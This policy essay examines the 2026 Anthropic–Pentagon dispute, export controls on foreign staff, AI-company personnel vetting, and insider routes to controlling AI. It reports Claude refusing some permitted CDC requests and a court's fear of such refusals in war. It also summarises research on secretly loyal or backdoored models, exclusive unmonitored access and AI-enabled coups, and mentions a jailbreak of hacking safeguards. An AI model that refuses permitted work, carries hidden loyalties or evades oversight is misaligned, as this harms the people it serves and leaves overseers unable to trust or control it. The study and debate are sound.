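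The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before trusting it with classified projects. The department then granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified work. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security customers, since March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

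Anthropic could not investigate the department's generals, so it set contract terms on how the department could use Claude. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill people without human control. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or prevent violations, so it had to trust the department to comply.

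In the autumn of 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The department believed that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February 2026 that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

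Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law that could force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, though Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

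Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later described a much narrower restriction, telling the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers' work.

The formal designation, in March, rested on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

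In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was illegal. The law behind it concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation, but neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it. The department then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, and that it could no longer trust the company after its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press.

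A sabotaged update is possible in principle. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, but a backdoor might pass those tests if none of them triggered it. The same is true of any supplier's model, which weakens the department's argument. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

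Judge Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. The four-page memo justifying the designation was written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Two days after signing the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

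In Washington, D.C., a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

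That fear had a small precedent. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. Still, a similar refusal could be much more serious in a war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of danger the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction is useful for vetting generally, because a customer can plan around a stated limit or buy from someone else, but may discover a hidden one only when the system fails. Giving both kinds of supplier the same label may teach suppliers to keep quiet about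 their limits.

The department's position is easiest to defend as a purchasing decision, and Judge Lin agreed that it may choose any AI supplier it likes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael arguing on 20 November that, because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a tool that cannot be used to develop weapons is a risk to its supply chain.

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying it. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to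 any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The White House has tried to make the government less dependent on any one AI company. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, national-security agencies are to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and to bring in several competing suppliers quickly. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks it leaves open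 who has the authority to set limits on the government's use of AI, and he wants Congress to set them. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

Each side found the other hard to replace. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures took effect again, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

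## Nationality, employment law and the government's role

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's conduct as a supplier, but Commerce based its restriction on employees' nationality, regardless of their conduct. Frontier developers employ so many foreign researchers that a lasting rule of this kind would change who builds advanced AI in the United States.

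### Bar, vet or leave it to the companies

Before President Trump signed an executive order on AI that June, administration officials floated barring foreign employees at US developers from using frontier models. The industry objected, and the order did not include the idea, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that a number of Trump officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Supporters of a ban can point to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to support intelligence work, and to the pressure a state can put on an employee's parents. Either could affect an honest employee, so on this view checking each person's character isn't enough.

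The campaign group Humans First has raised similar concerns without calling for a ban. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argues that a spy doesn't need to steal a model, because "you can just find out what they're working on", according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

The Just Security article that grades checks by access argues for vetting each person by their conduct and ties. It warns that presuming every foreign national is a risk would lose the advantage that vetting is meant to protect. The article is about foreign employees, but a citizen with a hidden stake in a foreign start-up would raise the same concern.

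AI companies have mostly argued for the freedom to hire whom they like. In June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026, citing The Information). In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, 2026). Neither argument rules out government help with vetting, though a stricter version would leave all vetting to companies, under the same employment law as any other firm.

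A developer knows its own jobs better than any official. But it doesn't bear the whole loss if a foreign military gets its model weights, so it will probably spend less on vetting than would be best for the country. That is a reason for some government role, but not for barring people by nationality.

### What employment law forbids

Two federal laws limit what a company can do about nationality on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. That ban protects only citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so it does not cover an engineer on a temporary work visa.

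Both laws have security exceptions, but a company can't invoke either one just because it fears espionage. An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Under Title VII, it may reject someone who fails a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job.

These rules can make a broad policy legally safer than a targeted one. Suppose a developer stops hiring Chinese engineers on work visas but still hires Indian engineers on the same visas. The Chinese applicants could sue for national-origin discrimination. That claim would be harder to make if the developer stopped hiring anyone on a work visa. Applicants might still have other claims, because some courts apply an older civil-rights law to non-citizens and state law may protect them too. The broader policy would turn away more honest people without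 necessarily keeping out more spies.

Employers can also be too restrictive when they try to obey export law. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

California adds a privacy rule, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life, it must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent checks for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the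 employment candidate".

Lyons has a point, since a report that names an informant or explains how investigators found a hidden company would help a real spy. But an honest applicant may need a copy of the report to show that the investigator confused him with someone of the same name. The conflict is also limited because ICRAA mainly governs reports from outside firms, so a company that interviews applicants itself avoids much of it. The law also relaxes the notice rules when an employer already suspects misconduct. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and keep them for other jobs.

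### Deemed exports and control plans

Export law sometimes requires companies to distinguish between people by nationality, which employment law discourages. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Explaining a controlled method to a Chinese national in San Francisco may therefore require the same licence as emailing it to someone in Beijing.

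Export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons rather than "foreign persons", so a company can generally share controlled technology with them without a licence. The deemed-export rule would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, because he was a permanent resident.

The US Commerce and State Departments determine a person's nationality differently. For civilian technology with military uses, Commerce considers someone's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department, which runs the arms rules known as ITAR, considers every citizenship a person holds or has held. If a researcher born in China became a Canadian citizen, Commerce would treat her as Canadian, while the State Department would treat her as both Canadian and Chinese.

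Each deemed-export licence covers one person. The employer submits a résumé, officials assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on, and the employee cannot do the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let employers share controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For arms-related technical data, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

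Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI developer could use a plan to keep a Chinese biologist off tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, while letting him use the same model for other work.

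The "substantive contacts" test that Just Security recommends comes from section 126.18 of ITAR. The State Department wrote that section for foreign companies that already have permission to receive US defence technology. Under it, they can let an employee from another country see the technology if they have screened that person for these contacts. If the screening finds any, the company must presume that the employee is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Because the section is for foreign companies, an American developer would be borrowing its test rather than relying on its exemption.

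Nationality still affects the contacts test, because continuing contact with nationals of a restricted country can count. An engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday clearly has such contact, while a citizen whom Chinese intelligence recruited last month may have none that a questionnaire would find. Immigrants will therefore trigger the test more often than other people, whatever their intentions. The test is still fairer than a nationality bar, because the engineer can explain her phone calls but can't change where she was born.

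### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 a few days before the government acted. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to stop customers from using its hacking abilities. Amazon told officials about a possible jailbreak, or way around those safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The State of AI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials told Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that other public models could find the same flaws.

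At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

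Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them that night. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", but if Lutnick used "foreign person" in its usual legal sense, permanent residents on the staff could have kept their access. Nearly a week later, many employees still had little idea why the government had imposed the restrictions, NDTV reported, citing The New York Times.

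Commerce had sent companies private letters of this type before. It normally uses them to require a licence for sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese firms that may be involved in weapons work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

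The order was legally new in other ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Earlier rules covered model weights, but the order seemed to treat a whole model as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

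Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models have the same abilities and who decides when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

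Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and promised the government access to models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It was unclear which assurances persuaded officials. The published terms cover safeguards and testing and do not mention checks on individual employees. The foreign staff regained access as a group, though their nationalities had not changed since 12 June. Officials were probably trying to restrict a product, and the employees lost access because export law treats people differently by nationality.

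Even so, the episode shows how disruptive a nationality rule could be. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that a general version might make it illegal to develop frontier models, given how many foreigners work on them. That probably goes too far, since Commerce could grant licences or exempt employees, as it did two weeks later. But a developer whose staff had to wait for licences would fall behind competitors without that delay.

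### NSPM-11's offer of help

The national-security memorandum that Trump had signed a week before the letter also offered AI companies help with vetting. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11, required defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The help could include threat intelligence, joint tests of AI systems and "assisting with personnel vetting".

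The government might recognise from its intelligence files that an applicant's former business partner is a foreign agent. Officials could also withhold sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, which Just Security suggests would ease the conflict with ICRAA.

Vetting is only an example of what the partnerships may include, and NSPM-11 has no rules on which employees to check, what officials may search or whether a rejected employee can appeal. Agencies also don't have to publish the partnerships, so it is unclear from the public record whether the government has vetted anyone for an AI company under the memorandum.

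The partnerships are voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), but the memorandum's threat to end contracts may pressure companies to join. The memorandum does not list declining help with vetting as a reason to end a contract. Still, a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may not want to be the only one that refuses.

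The memorandum doesn't require anyone to pass a check, so it probably doesn't trigger the security exceptions in employment law. A company that dismissed someone after an unfavourable recommendation might still have to defend the decision in court without being able to show the evidence.

### Two proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to involve the Pentagon. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance on insider threats. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would require large AI suppliers to report what they do, according to the news site The Vanguard USA.

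| | Jackson's amendment | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Pentagon contractors that develop, maintain or run AI systems for it and have access to models or related information | Companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did |
| What the company must do | Nothing | Report its vetting policies, access controls and other security measures with any bid, and recertify every 90 days |
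| Incidents | No reporting duty | Report material breaches, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national security risk |
| What the Pentagon must do | Issue guidance within 180 days and report to Congress by July 2028 | Write the rules within 180 days and pass urgent notices to Congress within seven days |

Neither proposal would set a minimum standard for vetting. Under S. 5601, a company that ran only basic identity checks could comply by accurately reporting that. But the reports would help the Pentagon compare suppliers and refuse to buy from those with the weakest vetting, which it can't do well today because frontier developers publish so little about their screening. The public might still learn nothing, since the reports would go to the Pentagon.

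The bill could also miss a developer that doesn't sell to the military. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May, though the bill could still cover Anthropic's technology if a large contractor used it.

Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. S. 5601 was introduced on 29 September and went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but an attempt to start debate on the Senate's version had failed on 14 July. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. No final defence bill therefore existed that could contain Jackson's guidance, and the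 text he submitted in June doesn't show whether the House adopted it.

### How many researchers a bar would affect

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. A bar on foreign nationals would affect fewer people, because the figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

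Just Security also cites MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work. Thirty-eight percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo found that 72 percent of the China-educated researchers it tracked now work at US institutions. These figures cover only people who publish, and many engineers at frontier developers do not. No developer has published the nationalities of its staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many people a bar would remove from OpenAI's research teams, for example.

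Excluded researchers could also move to China, which recruits scientists, including some with no ties to the country, through programmes such as Qiming. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The controls lasted less than three weeks, probably too short a time to test his prediction, but an earlier government campaign offers some evidence.

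### After the China Initiative

In November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The initiative also prosecuted academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs from American grant agencies. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and some of the others were awaiting trial or outside the country. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, after complaints that it made people of Chinese descent feel under suspicion.

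Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they report that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

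The survey has no earlier round to compare with, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer it. Many people who think about leaving never do. Records of where scientists work are better evidence of how many left. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, which tracked changes in the affiliations on scientists' papers, reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. Two-thirds of those who left went to China.

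Some of the people who left would have done so anyway, because the pandemic made travel and visas harder and Chinese universities were offering more money. The rise in departures is therefore a rough upper limit on the number the initiative caused, unless those other changes also kept some people in the United States. The results come from universities, where salaries are far lower than at AI companies. An engineer with millions of dollars in unsold shares may be slower to leave, but a ban on using the company's best models would give her a stronger reason to go than fear of an investigation would.

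### Does nationality predict risk?

Foreign-born people appear in espionage cases more often than their share of the population would suggest. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, estimated the rates for 1990 to 2019 in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). Each year, the authorities identified about one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents as having committed espionage or a related crime, about six times the rate for native-born Americans (one in 13.1 million).

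Part of the gap may exist because investigators look harder at immigrants. Some of the crimes are export violations rather than spying, and the estimate groups naturalised citizens with people on visas. But suppose the ratio is right and applies to foreign nationals at an AI company.

If 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example were foreign nationals, and they were six times as likely to be hostile as their colleagues, they would account for three of the company's five hostile employees. Barring foreign nationals would remove those three along with 997 honest people, and leave the other two. If the company then hired 1,000 citizens as replacements, they would include an average of 0.5 hostile employees.

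The imaginary screening check in the earlier example was 16 times as likely to flag a hostile employee as an honest one, whereas a bar on foreign nationals is only three times as likely to exclude a hostile employee as an honest one. The bar's mistakes also do more harm, because honest employees lose their jobs instead of just getting a closer look. Even if foreign nationals were 60 times as likely to be hostile as other employees, more than 99 percent of the people excluded would be honest.

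Supporters of a bar could accept this arithmetic and reply that one stolen model might do more harm than the loss of 997 good researchers. That argument is much stronger for a few jobs than for a whole company. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and four of them are foreign nationals. On the same assumptions, replacing those four with citizens would reduce the chance that one of their posts goes to a hostile person from about 1.2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the company would have to move only four people. Some companies might reasonably accept moving them to protect weights that a foreign military would badly want.

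However, thorough vetting of all 20 could remove much of the same risk and would also cover the 16 citizens. A foreign service that knows a company admits only citizens can recruit a citizen, as Cuba did with Ana Montes. Nationality is a sensible reason to ask an extra question about family or money abroad, but it predicts too little to decide whether to admit someone, except perhaps in the few jobs where a single mistake would be disastrous.

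### What the government would learn and decide

A government that vetted AI companies' staff would gather sensitive information about the companies and their employees. To check an engineer, officials need her name, employer and foreign contacts, and probably some idea of what she works on. If a company sent them the names of everyone joining a secret project, they could infer how large the project was and which skills it needed. They would also learn about the debts and relatives of people who had never applied for a government job.

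Axios reported in August 2026 that an unpublished White House framework for reviewing powerful models would require detailed logs of who had access to them. These logs would help investigators after a theft, but officials could also combine them with vetting files to see which employees used which models.

Although the scheme would be voluntary, most companies would probably follow the government's hiring recommendations every time, so officials would in practice decide who could take the job. A company that receives an unexplained "no" can't weigh it against an engineer's six years of good work. If it hires her anyway and she later steals something, it will have to explain why it ignored the warning. Officials could also delay a company's projects by taking months to answer.

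Officials decide ordinary security clearances using the published SEAD-4 guidelines. If they propose to refuse a contractor's employee, that person can get written reasons and ask for a hearing. But non-citizens normally can't hold a clearance, so the government would need a separate process to help vet foreign AI staff. It could build in similar protections by publishing its criteria, answering within 30 days and letting a judge with access to the secret evidence hear appeals.

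## How admission decisions shape who controls powerful AI

Officials who can block an engineer's appointment have some control over an AI company, even if they never touch its models. A person can gain control of an AI system by taking it, holding formal office, becoming indispensable, or shaping whom the system serves. Most vetting is designed to stop people from taking a system, so someone who passes every check can still gain control in the other three ways.

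### Four routes to control

If a company clears a hostile person for access, that person may be able to take an AI system, for example by copying its weights. The same can happen if the company never checks someone who has access in practice, such as a cloud supplier's technician.

A chief executive or director can control an AI system openly, with help from the company's lawyers. Vetting people in these roles tends to fail because nobody is well placed to do it. A head of security who reports to the chief executive can hardly investigate her, and directors who are old friends of a founder may not want to investigate him. An investor with enough votes can choose directors, so careless vetting of investors can also put the wrong person on the board.

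A person with little formal power may still get their way because the company depends on them. Elon Musk has called the recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, "the linchpin" of the company's success, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Funders can be just as hard to replace, and so can the people who bring them in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began seeking money from Microsoft in 2018 and secured $1 billion, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Vetting usually misses this kind of power because it looks for misconduct, and being useful isn't misconduct. To catch it, a company would also have to review how much it depends on the person, for example by asking who could finish a training run if the lead researcher left.

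The last route is to shape whom a system serves. Some developers write a "model spec", a document that describes how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow it. Whoever decides whose instructions take priority affects every copy of the model, and may do so openly or by planting a secret loyalty. A company leaves this route open if it thoroughly vets people who can copy the weights but only lightly checks people who can change the training. Even thorough checks on engineers won't help if an executive can order the change.

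### The Forethought argument

The most detailed account of where this could lead is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. AI systems that could replace them would remove that limit.

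For that to happen, AI would have to surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and many copies of it would have to run at once. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of such a system, if each was as efficient as a human brain. A few people would also have to be able to direct those copies without anyone stopping them.

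The paper describes several ways a few people could get into that position. One is through AI systems openly loyal to a leader. Suppose a developer's managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity, and the developer then replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers might have refused a legal but dangerous order, but the system would carry it out.

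Secret loyalties are harder to notice. Davidson and colleagues think that executives at a leading developer are the most likely to build them into AI systems, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. If AI systems did most of the development work, one secretly loyal generation could help make the next one loyal. Governments and armies might eventually install such systems without knowing who they really served.

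Exclusive access means a small group keeps the most capable systems to itself. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public, and perhaps from ordinary employees. The chief executive could demand unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows her down, and few employees could stop her.

These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research models could use them to introduce loyalties that nobody else has the tools to detect.

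### Objections to the argument

The most obvious objection is that today's AI is not capable enough, and Davidson and colleagues agreed in their April 2025 paper that all three dangers depend on systems much more advanced than those available then. They cite company leaders who expect such systems within years, and a 2023 survey of researchers whose median forecasts ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. Models have improved a great deal since the paper was published, but Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf.

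A second reason for doubt is that generals test weapons carefully and have good reason to distrust a robot that might obey someone else. Davidson and colleagues reply that the fear of falling behind a rival could rush the generals. They add that a group with exclusive access to powerful AI might not need military robots already in service, because it could hack into other systems or design new weapons in secret.

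Competition could also prevent a takeover. If five companies have similar models, each can examine what the others sell to governments. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single dominant developer would be much more dangerous. They expect the number of developers to shrink, but list evidence against this. One dataset of the models that were most expensive to train includes four groups before 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. They still expect rising costs, and AI that speeds up its own development, to favour whoever is ahead.

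The paper does not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. It suggests that the most plausible culprits would start out wanting something more modest, or come to believe that only they could prevent a catastrophe. This is a problem for vetting, because a careful investigation of a chief executive at her appointment might correctly find that she had no desire to seize power.

Preventing coups also conflicts with preventing theft. RAND wants fewer people to have access to model weights, while Davidson and colleagues want more people to have access to powerful models, so that no small group has them to itself. The two aims are partly compatible, since an auditor can use a model on the developer's computers without being able to copy it. Davidson and colleagues also make exceptions. For example, they would have several government bodies oversee military abilities instead of sharing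 them widely.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview supports both sides. The company withheld the model from the public, much as the paper predicted, but shared it with dozens of organisations, so a few executives did not have sole access for long.

### A company that is perfectly loyal to its founder

If an AI company with 1,000 employees had a screening process that never failed and admitted only people completely loyal to the founder, no spy would get in, and nobody would sell the model weights or leak to the press.

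One day, the founder tells her staff to train the next model to put her instructions above the law. At an ordinary company, this might require the cooperation of 20 people. If each of them had a 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting the order, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

At the founder's company, the chance that she will be reported is zero. The engineer who would have reported her was not hired, because the screening correctly identified him as possibly disloyal to her.

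The same formula gives the chance that a group includes at least one hostile insider and the chance that it includes at least one person who would object to a dangerous order, so shrinking the group lowers both. Suppose a company cuts the number of people who can change an AI's training from 20 to 2. If one person in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that the group includes a hostile insider falls from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If one person in 10 would object to a dangerous order, the chance that the group includes an objector falls from 88 percent to 19 percent.

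In practice, people influence each other's decisions. They find it easier to object once a colleague has done so, and they may stay silent because everyone else has. The exact figures therefore mean little, but a smaller group still generally has fewer potential objectors.

Vetting protects whoever sets the criteria. Rejecting the engineer was a success for the founder but a false positive for everyone else. The same process would have protected the public if it had selected people who obey the law and report serious wrongdoing, whoever commits it. US clearance rules make a similar distinction by requiring evaluators to consider allegiance to the United States, not to the sitting president.

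No frontier developer is known to screen people for loyalty to its founder. Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for commitment to a mission, which is safer because an employee can cite the mission when opposing the founder. This safeguard is weaker if the founder also has final authority over what the mission requires.

Perfect loyalty from staff would be risky even with an admirable founder. She might change her mind about what power is for, or fall ill and hand control to somebody worse. Staff who had promised to follow her would have no agreed way to decide when to stop following.

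### Why rulers hire mediocre ministers

So far, leaders who want loyal staff have usually had to accept less able ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a paper about a ruler choosing a minister. Gehlbach, who studies autocracy, calls theirs the first model of this trade-off.

In a simplified version of the model, a ruler appoints a minister, knowing that an enemy may later plot against him. The enemy offers the minister a reward for helping. Some enemies are strong enough to win with the minister's help, while others would fail even with it. The minister doesn't know which kind he is facing, but a more competent minister is better at judging. He collects the reward if he joins a plot that succeeds, but the ruler punishes him if it fails.

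Competence can make a minister dangerous to his ruler. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of the ruler's enemies are strong, and that the minister would lose as much from a failed betrayal as he would gain from a successful one. He will then betray the ruler only if he thinks the plot has more than a 50 percent chance of success.

A minister who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones will always put the chance at 30 percent, so he stays loyal. Now suppose the ruler hires a minister who judges enemies correctly 90 percent of the time. When this minister concludes that an enemy is strong, the chance that he is right is:

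(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 percent

The minister therefore joins the plot. The ruler will fall to 27 percent of the enemies who approach this minister and to none of those who approach the mediocre one. With these numbers, the ruler is safe only with a minister who judges correctly less than 70 percent of the time.

A weak ruler has to accept even less. If 45 percent of enemies were strong, the limit would fall from 70 percent to 55. The ruler could try to buy loyalty instead, but the minister may doubt the ruler's promises. Threats have a similar problem, because the ruler can't punish anyone if the plot succeeds.

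A co-author called the paper's model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). He thought such models gave a rough idea of how things work but were often impractical for precise estimates.

An AI company resembles the model only in part. The minister's competence is the ability to judge who will win a power struggle. That skill is useful to a senior executive but has little to do with training neural networks, so a founder has less reason to fear a brilliant engineer than a brilliant deputy. A later model, in Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), fits technical staff better because the subordinate also has another job, such as running the economy. Able people have better options elsewhere, so they have less reason to keep a particular leader in power. That is certainly true of AI researchers,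 who can move to a rival or start their own company.

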